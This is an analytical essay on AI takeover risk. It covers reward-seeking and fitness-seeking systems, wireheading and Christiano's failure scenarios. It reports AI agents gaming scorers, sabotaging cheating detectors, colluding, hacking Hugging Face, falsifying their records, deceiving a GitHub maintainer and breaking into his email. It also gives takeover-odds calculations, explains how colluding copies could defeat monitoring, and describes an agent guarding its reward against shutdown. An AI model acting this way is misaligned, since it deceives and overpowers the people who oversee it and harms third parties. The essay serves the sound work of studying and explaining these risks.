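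This dispute is partly about words, since the training algorithm's target differs from the trained system's target, and Turner's claim concerns the second. But it is also about what trained systems might do. Language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models, so a model can form the idea of a score, guess how the scoring works and plan accordingly, even if nobody built it to predict rewards. Turner is right that training by reward doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. It still might, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

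Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, where a model finds a solution its developers didn't intend, such as writing the expected answers into its code. A model that is only a bundle of habits can do this without seeking reward.

### Systems that want to do well

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, treats reward-seekers as one kind of "fitness-seeker" in its essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. A fitness-seeker is a system that aims to do well in training and evaluation. Another kind wants training to reinforce each action it takes, and a third wants developers to keep using it, whatever its score. The essay contrasts all of these with a "classic schemer", which fakes good behaviour to pursue a long-term goal that it can reach only by controlling the world.

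Fitness-seekers lack ambition. People can usually give them what they want using few resources and without losing any power. A high score is a number in a computer, so providing one takes far fewer resources than providing a planet's worth of zinc.

Reward-seekers are also selfish, which makes them poor conspirators. Each cares only about the reward for its current episode, the stretch of work that a single score covers. Two copies of the same reward-seeker therefore have no goal in common, and one would report the other if that earned it a better score. This is Barnett's point about indexical preferences. Developers can use this selfishness by setting one copy to monitor another, since the monitor gains nothing by covering up what it sees.

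People will probably notice fitness-seekers. A schemer can behave perfectly for years, but a system that cares only about its present task has to get what it wants now. It will try odd ways of scoring well, and it may make brazen attempts to rescue a task that is going badly. Some fitness-seekers would admit to being misaligned if the developers rewarded them for it.

These traits are weakest in systems that want to stay in use. Such a system has a reason to hide anything that might lead developers to withdraw or retrain it, including misbehaviour by other copies.

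### When would a satisfied system rebel?

Under the decision rule given earlier, a system attempts a takeover when its chance of success makes the gamble better than complying. Suppose a reward-seeker values a perfect score at 100 and a failed takeover at 0, and winning control would guarantee a perfect score. If honest work gets it 70, it should rebel only when its chance of success is above 0.70. If the developers promise it 99 for cooperating, the threshold rises to 0.99. Redwood Research calls this satiating the system, and suggests that it could also free a mostly well-meaning model to concentrate on being helpful.

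The promise has to be believable. If the system thinks there is a 20 percent chance the developers will break their word and leave it with nothing, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 99, or about 79, and the threshold falls to 0.79. By the same calculation, satiation stops working at very high levels of ability, because a system that is 99.9 percent sure of winning may find force more reliable than even a trustworthy promise. This is why Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers capable of an easy takeover would probably attempt one.

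At the opposite extreme, a low p doesn't protect anyone. Suppose a developer gives the system a task that nobody can complete honestly, so complying is worth 0. If a failed attempt to cheat is also worth 0, any chance of success makes cheating worth trying, even for a system that is no more ambitious than before.

Like the coffee-delivering system mentioned earlier, a reward-seeker with an hour-long episode gains nothing from a slow takeover. Redwood Research therefore sees much more risk in giving a reward-seeker a huge assignment, such as advancing the frontier of AI, than in dividing the work among many copies with small budgets and separate scores. But small assignments make the copies worse at working together, which a company in a race may not want to accept.

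### How safe aims could become unsafe ones

All these calculations assume that the system's aims don't change. Redwood Research doubts this, and thinks a system's aims at deployment are a poor guide to its aims months later. One copy among millions might start to pursue something ambitious, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task. It might also tell a small lie about its work, then a larger one to protect the first, until it had a lot to lose from being found out.

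Another cause applies only to reward-seekers. They were always scored in training but may not be once deployed, and a system that notices this has to decide what seeking reward now means. It might act as if it were still being scored, or it might start to reflect on what it really wants, and nobody can predict what it would conclude.

An ambitious aim could then spread between copies. A copy with a long-term goal would want others to work toward it, and could recruit them through shared memory files, chat channels or common code. A copy that cares only about its current score has no reason to spread its outlook. Spread of this general kind has already happened by accident. For a while in 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, which Redwood Research interprets as a stray trait passing from one copy to others.

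The other danger is manipulation. An AI that developers can easily satisfy is also easy for others to bribe. An ambitious AI, or a human plotter, could promise a fitness-seeker a perfect score of 100 in return for its help. If the plot has an even chance of success, the offer has an expected score of 50. A system that gets 99 from its developers will refuse it, but one that gets 30 will accept. So satiation also protects against bribery, until the plotters look likely to win. The monitor that had no reason to cover for another copy would then have one, because the winners could reward it retroactively.

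Redwood Research thinks an AI plotting a takeover might not even have to offer other AIs a reward for their help. A clever system could guess that whoever ends up in charge will reward those who helped, and act on that guess. This is speculative, as the essay says of its whole analysis. In the more ordinary case, one AI sends another a message offering help with its score, so the second AI doesn't have to guess.

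When developers catch a model cheating, they usually train it not to do what they caught, which can also make the problem worse. If the training removes the visible cheating but leaves the motive, they have selected for a model that cheats where they can't see it. A model that plans around inspections is closer to a schemer than the original was.

### Cheating in 2025

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of AI-research tasks but in under 1 percent on a larger set of mostly software tasks. The model could see the scoring code on the research tasks, which may explain the difference. These results fit a system that seeks high scores, but they also fit one with a habit of using whatever is available.

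In November 2025, Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat changes a model in other ways. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to fool programming tests, then trained it by reward on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it scored worse on tests of its general behaviour and misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it deliberately weakened the code in 12 percent of trials. When they asked about its goals, its reasoning showed it feigning good ones in about half of its answers.

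The study counts against the view that cheating is a contained defect, because the model seems to have learned something broader than a set of tricks, perhaps that it was the kind of system that deceives its developers. But the study isn't evidence that the model planned to take power. A model that habitually cheats would weaken a cheating detector even without such a plan, and the researchers had supplied the tricks themselves to make sure the model found them.

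When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, the model still cheated on them but mostly stayed honest elsewhere. Researchers call this remedy inoculation prompting. Its success suggests that what a model learns from a flawed reward depends partly on what the cheating means in context, so the same reward can produce quite different aims. Redwood Research considers it one of the more promising ways to prevent fitness-seeking, but worries that it might teach a model to keep its real motives separate from its behavior in training.

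### The Hugging Face attack

The swarm behind Amodei's warning offers much richer evidence. In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to extract hidden data called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

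OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The company didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

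Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used, was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find agents stealing the answers to their tasks. But within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. After reading a paper about the test, they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for doing it the wrong way. So they organised large projects to deceive the scorer, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the scorer worked.

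They were mistaken. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

This is about as close as anyone has come to Turner's pizza test outside a laboratory exercise. The agents already had the flag and had concluded that the task as set was impossible, yet they went on for days, at great effort, because they believed that what they had wouldn't earn a pass. That looks like pursuit of a score rather than of the flag or a solution to the task, and it is hard to put down to habit. It also fits the calculation for a system with nothing to lose, since honest work on an impossible task would have earned nothing.

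Other facts fit reward-seeking much less well. Agents ran risky experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Some crashed or ended their own runs in the process. A pure reward-seeker wouldn't do that. Part of the explanation may be that these agents had little left to lose. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out, and told some that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early. But even an agent with nothing to lose would gain no reward by helping. Wijk and colleagues, who had no mandate to investigate the cause, report that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and that one OpenAI researcher thought training on cooperative tasks could explain it.

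Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack took part, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their instructions. The selfishness that makes fitness-seekers safer therefore failed its first large test, although nobody knows whether these agents were fitness-seekers in the full sense.

Whether or not the agents were seeking power, they certainly acquired some: administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems, access to the open internet and a foothold in another company's servers. Their projects also outlived the agents that began them. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others. An aim can evidently last longer than any one agent that holds it, which weakens the objection that AI systems are too short-lived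 to be rivals.

But the agents were still trying to pass a test. They took an interest in Hugging Face while they hoped to learn about the scorer there, and the newcomer who had directed so much of the work seems to have lost interest when the break-in showed no connection to the test. Their attempts at concealment had the same aim. At least 20 percent of the agents whose records the investigators read showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7 percent managed to falsify parts of them in small trials. Whenever the investigators saw an agent give a reason, it was trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

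The evidence has gaps. The investigators spent six days on the review and looked almost entirely at the week of July 7 to 13. They had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part, to read most of the records. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

### Over halfway to a takeover?

Cotra judges the incident to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so its code would pass. She says the behaviour had grown in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed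 over more of its work, the agents could gain control over how the company built later models, and governments that depended on those models might lose control too.

A commenter on the essay proposed a simpler reading, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that sending messages, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for doing so.

The simpler reading is the better account of what the agents wanted in July. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because Cotra's argument doesn't depend on their having wanted anything else. Hiding from a scorer and hiding from people take much the same skills, and she notes that the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had happened to care about human investigators. But the incident doesn't show why they would start to care. In her scenario, agents keep up a hidden operation for months or years, which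 requires a motive that lasts longer than a test. The instability that Redwood Research describes could produce such a motive, and so could very long tasks, but nobody has yet seen either do so on this scale.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, places the attack in a longer series of incidents. OpenAI's agents began to break loose inside the company in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, with larger waves of online activity in June. The company's researchers had several chances to notice a pattern, which supports the claim that fitness-seekers are noticeable, but not the hope that noticing them will be enough. In September, Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

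In a smaller case that same summer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude a hacking challenge. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts that the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and that a human maintainer was an obstacle. The agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the first agent's request was reasonable. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

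Everything this agent did also served its assigned challenge, and there is no sign that it wanted influence over the maintainer once the challenge was over. Its operation was far smaller than the Hugging Face swarm's. But it lied to a human because he was an obstacle, which is closer to what the takeover argument predicts than the swarm's deceptions, which were aimed at a scoring program.

### Christiano's warning

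Paul Christiano used the case in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years, and said that nothing else he had to say mattered more. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview published in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent.

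In 2014 he told Grace's readers that no small team was likely to outgrow the world. His view has changed a lot since then, but not quite reversed. He now speaks of AI systems in the plural, and his warning doesn't require one project to get far ahead of the others. But he expects much faster progress, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He also knows the training methods firsthand, because he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they like.

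His argument for how an AI could take over starts from the reward, and it doesn't require anyone to build a machine that wants to rule the world. Training rewards a system for getting a high score, which isn't the same as helping. As systems become more capable, they find more ways to score well without helping, and some of those ways involve deceiving people or getting around them. A system much more capable than its supervisors could do this so well that they could no longer correct it.

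Christiano also said that such a system might resist being stopped by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against one another. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that if a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not be able to tell whether an AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. Christiano added that systems already notice when people are testing them and adjust to what they think the tester wants to see. If so, the period in which fitness-seekers are easy to spot may be short and may be ending.

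The argument is weak where it moves from cheating on a task to opposing human control in general. Every case so far is one of cheating on a task. A reward-seeker with an hour's work would gain nothing from bringing down a government, and if its developers gave it an easy honest way to score well, it would have little reason to deceive them even during that hour. Christiano's argument is much stronger for systems whose tasks run for months and whose scores depend on results in the world, such as a company's profits or the progress of its research. For these systems, people who might interfere next month are an obstacle in the same sense as the GitHub maintainer was. Companies are now building agents for such work, and developers still decide how long a single task lasts and what counts towards its score.

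## Whether an AI in control of its own reward would still seek power

A system whose only goal is a high score might not have to deceive or bargain with anyone. It could seize the machinery that delivers the score and set it to the maximum, instead of doing what its designers meant to reward. Researchers call this wireheading. The word comes from neuroscience, where it refers to stimulating the brain's reward centre directly, as Yampolskiy explains in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*.

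Some people see wireheading as a natural safeguard against an AI takeover. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach put this idea into a joke called the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. As quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, it holds that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function".

A LessWrong post, *The Lebowski Theorem*, sets out the serious version of the argument that an AI in control of its own reward would not seek power. Suppose developers reward an AI for every smile its cameras record. It could fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, as people have long feared, but it could get the same reward faster and with less risk by showing its cameras pictures of smiles or raising the smile count directly. For almost any catastrophic plan, there is probably an easier way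 to get the reward by tampering with how it is measured, which is called wireheading. An AI that did this would have all it wanted and no reason to take over.

The usual reply is that a capable AI would refuse to tamper with its own reward. A chess machine, for example, would understand that changing its tally of wins isn't the same as winning. The post argues that if a machine can understand what winning means, developers should also be able to teach it what avoiding a catastrophe means. This objection is fair, but developers would have to succeed with every powerful system they built.

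The safeguard could work only for an AI that wants reward itself. An AI that wants to win at chess or accumulate cash gains nothing from a false count of its wins or money. A commenter under the post pointed out that people would turn off a reward-seeking AI in a few days if it only set its reward to the maximum. It could enjoy the maximum until the sun burned out if it also built a second AI to protect that reward.

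### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) turned this worry into an argument with explicit assumptions. Michael Cohen explains the argument step by step in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Developers will never have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, but the argument assumes they do. The number is always right, which rules out a misspecified reward. The developers point a camera at the box, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise its reward.

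To do that well, the agent has to infer what its reward depends on. It might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. Both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far, because the camera has always pointed at the box.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes through the camera. It therefore drops the box hypothesis and starts trying to control the camera's input.

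The University of Oxford article *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile, and glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens. The agent then has a reason to leave the photograph in place. The article compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the habit would not impair its ability to plan.

An AI that gets its reward by looking at a piece of paper could still have reason to seek power, because somebody might take the paper away. The Lebowski theorem implies instead that it would be content to keep looking. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier paper from 2020, describes how a powerful agent could protect its reward. It would take over the world, neutralise the people who could threaten it and then give itself the maximum reward. After that it would turn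 to rarer threats, such as comets. Cohen says that if it could raise its chance of a million years of perfect reward from 99.9999 percent to 99.99999 percent, it would do so. Nothing in its aim gives it a reason to save energy. In an article that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with it for "every joule of usable energy on Earth" and would lose.

The podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't just change a number in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that it might, but that it would still have to stop people from shutting it down the next day. Even a reliable off-switch might not help, because the agent could first start a second program to guard its reward, and that program would keep running after people switched off the agent.

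Developers might try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count, for instance by pressing a button whenever it cheats. But the agent could amend the camera hypothesis slightly, so that reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Any correction has to reach the agent through some physical channel, which the agent could also try to control. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too unwieldy for the agent to take seriously, and would like researchers to investigate this.

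### Six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions about very advanced agents. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely each one is to fail when developers aren't deliberately trying to break it. Each row of the table gives his estimate of the chance that an assumption fails for at least a given share of these agents. He made all the figures more optimistic than his real views.

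| Assumption | Share of agents | Chance that it fails for at least that share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | 5% | 10% |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | 40% | 40% |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | 35% | 25% |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | 30% | 30% |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out | 10% | 15% |
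| It can beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | 1% | 5% |

Cohen therefore most doubts the assumptions that an AI would learn rationally, could run tests easily and would have no bias. He has designed a theoretical pessimistic agent that doesn't learn in the assumed way. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible hypothesis predicts, so it rates unfamiliar plans poorly. When it rates all its options poorly, it asks a human mentor to act instead.

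How strongly an agent favors the simpler explanation of its reward depends on what it has to know for its task. An agent that has only played simulated chess would find it much simpler to believe that winning brings reward than that it is on a planet where a computer keeps score, so it would never test the more complicated idea. But an agent that runs a business has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the idea that its reward depends on what a camera sees adds very little to what it already believes.

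Even if most agents broke one of these assumptions, a single agent that satisfied them all might be enough to cause a disaster. If ten groups each ran one agent, and each agent independently had an 80 percent chance of breaking some assumption, the chance that all ten did would be only about 11 percent. Cohen estimates a 10 percent chance that every dangerous agent breaks at least one. He then adds the chances that laws, surveillance or the developers' own caution prevent a disaster, and estimates that the chance of survival is at most 61 percent if developers deploy human-level AI by 2070. That total is a sum of personal guesses and is much less informative than the list of assumptions.

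The last two assumptions concern the ability to win, which is far from guaranteed, as earlier sections showed. Cohen agrees that an AI with only human-level ability could not take over. He also expects an agent that can't take over to behave, because people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Whether greater security is worth attempting a takeover depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Imagine an agent that already receives the full reward of 1 a year for complying. People might shut it down or something might break, so the probability that the reward will continue is 0.999 each year. A successful takeover would raise that probability to 0.99999, while a failed attempt would yield nothing.

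Let q be the probability that the reward continues for another year, and let d be the value the agent places on next year's reward compared with this year's. The expected value of all its rewards is

1 + dq + (dq)² + … = 1 / (1 − dq)

Under the decision rule given earlier, the agent should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is higher than the value of complying divided by the value of having taken over.

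| d | Value of complying | Value after a takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 9,091 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 990 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 91.0 | 99.9 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 10.00 | 99.1% |

A takeover makes this agent's reward likely to last longer but does not increase the amount it gets each year. An agent that values all years equally would accept odds of almost 99 to 1 against success to gain that security. With a yearly discount factor d of 0.9, reward 50 years from now is worth about half a percent of the same reward today, so making it safer is worth almost nothing.

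The 1 percent in the table is the lowest chance of success at which a patient agent would prefer attempting a takeover to complying forever. It might still wait for better odds, as might any system that expects to grow stronger. It would lose little by waiting, since five more years of complying carry only a 0.5 percent risk that its reward will end. The agents with the strongest motive for a takeover are therefore also the most willing to behave well for years before attempting one.

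The table also assumes that complying gives the agent the full reward. If complying gave only half, the agent with d at 0.9 would attempt a takeover at a 50 percent chance of success. A short horizon does much less to restrain an agent that is currently getting less than the full reward.

### Keeping the horizon short

Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to a sufficiently short-sighted agent. If an agent cares only about its next five rewards, giving up one of them to run an experiment is a large loss, and it has no time to take over anything. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would be dangerous. But the agent might be able to make the hour last longer by breaking the clock that ends it. Developers would then have to ask how quickly the agent could break the clock, which is probably much easier than taking over the world.

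To deal with such problems, Cohen proposed sealing the agent in a room with a human operator. The agent would care only about the rewards it received before the operator left, and opening the room early would end the session. It might flatter or manipulate the operator, but it would gain nothing by influencing what happened outside the room after the session. It could still learn from all its previous sessions, because caring only about the current session's rewards doesn't limit what it remembers.

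The drawback is that the agent can help only in ways that one person understands. Companies that want an agent to manage a project for a year would find this very restrictive. Short horizons also protect people only as long as a takeover would take longer than the horizon. Once an agent could complete one within the horizon, Thompson's warning about short-sighted systems applies.

### Agents that don't aim at reward

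Another reply is that trained systems may not aim at reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to learn early what raises the score in each game and then do that. Cohen argues that an agent that performs well across many new tasks must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and would discover that doing so works elsewhere too.

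The example shows that a capable agent would use its score as information about what to do, but not that it would value the score for its own sake. A person can spend an afternoon trying hard to beat a game without wanting to protect the scoreboard indefinitely. Whether training makes an agent value its score for its own sake is the open question from the previous section.

Developers could also design an agent to care about something other than future reward signals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when agents have an incentive to tamper with their rewards. In one proposed design, the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function, the rule that turns its observations into a score. It has no reason to rewrite that rule, because doing so would achieve nothing by the current rule. Cohen objects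 that the agent could still feed the rule false observations, and that the proposed remedy for this requires a complete model of the agent's surroundings, which nobody can supply for the real world.

An agent that stops receiving rewards after training can no longer use the paper to test the two hypotheses, so it remains unsure which is right. Cohen thinks a rational agent would then try to satisfy both. It would guard a piece of paper with a 1 on it and also work to raise the number on the box, which means making the world better. This could be quite good for people if the agent had enough resources for both. However, such an agent can't keep learning what its developers want, and Cohen doubts that many developers would give that up without a strong reason.

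### Imitating people

Cohen's preferred solution is to train AI systems only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A system that did so would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training would have pushed it hard towards being a good one.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator might take over anyway. In one, the imitator contains a part that decides what to think about in order to predict people accurately, and this part seizes the world's resources to make better predictions. They reply that its decisions have only affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest view it could form is that they affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to look for a way to affect the outside world.

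The argument is persuasive for pure imitators, but developers usually train a language model on human writing first and then train it further by reward. In Cohen's view, the further training gives the model an incentive to gain power that it didn't have before. Developers can limit this change by penalising the model for straying too far from what a person would do.

A related method, called quantilization, has the system choose at random from the better actions a person might take, for example the best 10 percent. This works well if the system knows exactly what people do. If it is unsure, it may assign a one-in-a-million chance to an action no person would ever take. A system that picks from the best trillionth of possible actions could then choose that action.

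### How training could lead there

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra described how ordinary training might produce an AI that seizes control of its reward. An imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, using human ratings and other measures of success. Alex learns to plan for the long term and figures out how Magma trains it. The people rating its work make mistakes, so Alex gets the most reward by doing good work, looking safe, and deceiving them when that earns a higher rating.

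Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research and technology in the outside world. Things change so fast that people no longer understand the details, though they still reward results that look good. At some point, Alex can get more reward by taking permanent control of its rewards and eliminating anyone who might interfere. If people stopped an early attempt and gave Alex a large negative reward for it, they might only teach it to be more patient.

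Cotra thought this would more likely than not end in a takeover if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training produces models able to transform science, and companies take only basic precautions. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to see where they led, not because she believed them. She also said the story was simpler and faster than what she expected.

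Alex doesn't need to experiment with a piece of paper in front of a camera to learn how its reward reaches it, because it already knows. Cotra's story therefore avoids one of the weaker assumptions in Cohen and colleagues' argument, that an agent loses little by experimenting. Alex doesn't have to want reward either, since control would also give it the freedom and resources to pursue other aims. But it must care about what happens after its current task, whereas the Hugging Face agents were only trying to pass a test.

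### Paying for security

Satisfying an AI's modest wants stops working as a safeguard once the AI is powerful enough to take over easily. Because people are unpredictable, the AI would take control to guarantee an outcome they might have given it anyway, a danger Redwood Research calls "outcome enforcement". A system that cares about its long-term future would have particular reason to do this, since its developers might build far more powerful AIs and stop keeping their promises to it.

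Redwood Research has some doubt that wanting a high score on one task would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. It also doubts that a system able to take over would still be a fitness-seeker. But a system might take a smaller step first, such as secretly running a copy of itself on the company's computers to look around without supervision. The copy would then have something to hide, and could plan how to avoid discovery while people could still correct it.

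In the horizon example, developers would have to offer the patient agent more security, because it already gets the maximum reward. If they could convince it that its reward would continue each year with probability 0.9999 instead of 0.999, it would need a 10 percent chance of success to attempt a takeover, up from 1 percent. At 0.99999, it would gain nothing even from a takeover that was certain to succeed.

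People can't easily promise an agent that its reward is secure. The reward is insecure largely because people can shut the agent down, and that is the power they most need to keep over a system they don't trust. They could promise to keep supplying the reward after taking the agent out of service, but the agent would have to believe that future managers and governments would keep the promise too, which is the same commitment problem that can make states go to war.

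Other AI systems might not protect people from such an agent. Cohen imagines the agent offering them maximum reward forever if they stay out of its way, and sees no reason for them to refuse. Even two equally strong agents, neither with a DSA over the other, could cooperate to secure both their rewards, for example by building a defence against comets that protects them both. Barnett's point that copies with selfish aims have little reason to unite is weaker here, because one agent can score highly without lowering another's score. They would still need to trust each other, as any allies in a takeover would.

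An AI that controlled its own reward would have no interest in ruling people and might be content with a number in a single computer, but it would not want anyone else to be able to change that number. Even if people gave it everything it wanted today, they could still be a threat to it because they might later change their minds.

Whether the AI would also take the energy people need to live depends again on its patience. With d at 0.99, a takeover that left a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year would be worth 99.9, and perfect safety would be worth 100. Further protection could add at most 0.1, so even a slight concern for people could outweigh it. With d at 1, cutting the remaining risk to a tenth would add 900,000, and a slight concern for people would not outweigh that gain.

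## Losing control without any single rival

An agent that wants to protect its reward indefinitely still has to overpower everyone who might interfere. Paul Christiano thinks people could lose control of the future without any one AI being able to do that. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) says that failure will probably look different from the usual image of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. He describes two other scenarios. In one, society gets more and more of what it can measure and less of what it wants. In the other, many AI systems behave well for years and then fail together.

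### Getting what people can measure

Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works best. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would make the country better is harder. Trial and error doesn't work for that, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning has the same limitation, because it is trial and error on an enormous scale.

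Many institutions face the same problem. The police can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. A company can raise its profits by improving its products or by manipulating its customers. People already take such shortcuts, but Christiano expects AI to find far more of them. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually choosing them would become too complicated for people, who would hand the task to AI systems that were themselves trained on some measure.

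Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper". Nobody in it builds a machine that seeks power. People really would get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong.

The problem can arise even when the measure tracks something people value. Suppose a city divides ten units of resources between two goods: a, which it measures, and b, which it doesn't. The true value of a split is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either good adds less value than the one before. The city starts with 3 units of a and 7 of b, and rewards an AI system for increasing a.

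| Units moved from b to a | a (the score) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The score rises at every step, but the true value peaks at an even split. A weak system that could move only two units would make the city better off, while a stronger one with the same reward would make it much worse off. If b were something people need to survive, such as clean water, the last row would be a disaster.

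Measuring more goods helps only if the city measures all the goods it values. If it valued a hundred and rewarded the system for ninety-nine, the system would still take everything from the hundredth. But the example assumes that nobody steps in. A city that tested its water every month might stop the system at 9 and 1.

### Why many systems could fail at once

In Christiano's other story, AI systems do want power, but there are many of them. A system that wants influence has good reason to score well in training, because scoring well gets it put to use. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He thought a model might learn to do roughly what its developers want before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But after that point, a little more influence-seeking might improve its score as much as a better grasp of its task would.

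These systems would be hard to weed out, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem harmless rewards seeming harmless. They would gain influence by being useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack caused a few automated systems to fail. Those failures would put other systems in unfamiliar conditions, and more would fail. Once people could no longer restore order, influence-seeking systems would have nothing more to gain from good behaviour. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would be left with capable systems they couldn't get rid of. People might also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order one day and their automated army ignored it.

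In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) explains how AI systems could turn on people together without planning it in advance. He imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most software and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AIs, because people are too slow and understand too little. If one system misbehaved, the others would stop or report it, but this protects people only as long as most of the others stay loyal.

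Suppose a takeover succeeds if at least 60 percent of the systems join in. Each system values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued good behaviour at 70. Under the decision rule given earlier, a system should join only if it thinks there is more than a 70 percent chance that enough others will. Without any change in their aims, the systems could all behave or all revolt, depending on what they expect the others to do. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup, and thinks a war could tip the balance by making it harder for people to notice and respond. In the example, a war might reduce the share needed from 60 percent to 20.

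This partly answers Barnett's objection that AIs are unlikely to unite. The systems would need only a similar flaw and a shared sense of when to act, not a common goal or a government. None of them would have a DSA alone, but together they could overpower everyone else. Similar training could easily produce similar flaws. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that failures are more likely to happen together when essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure.

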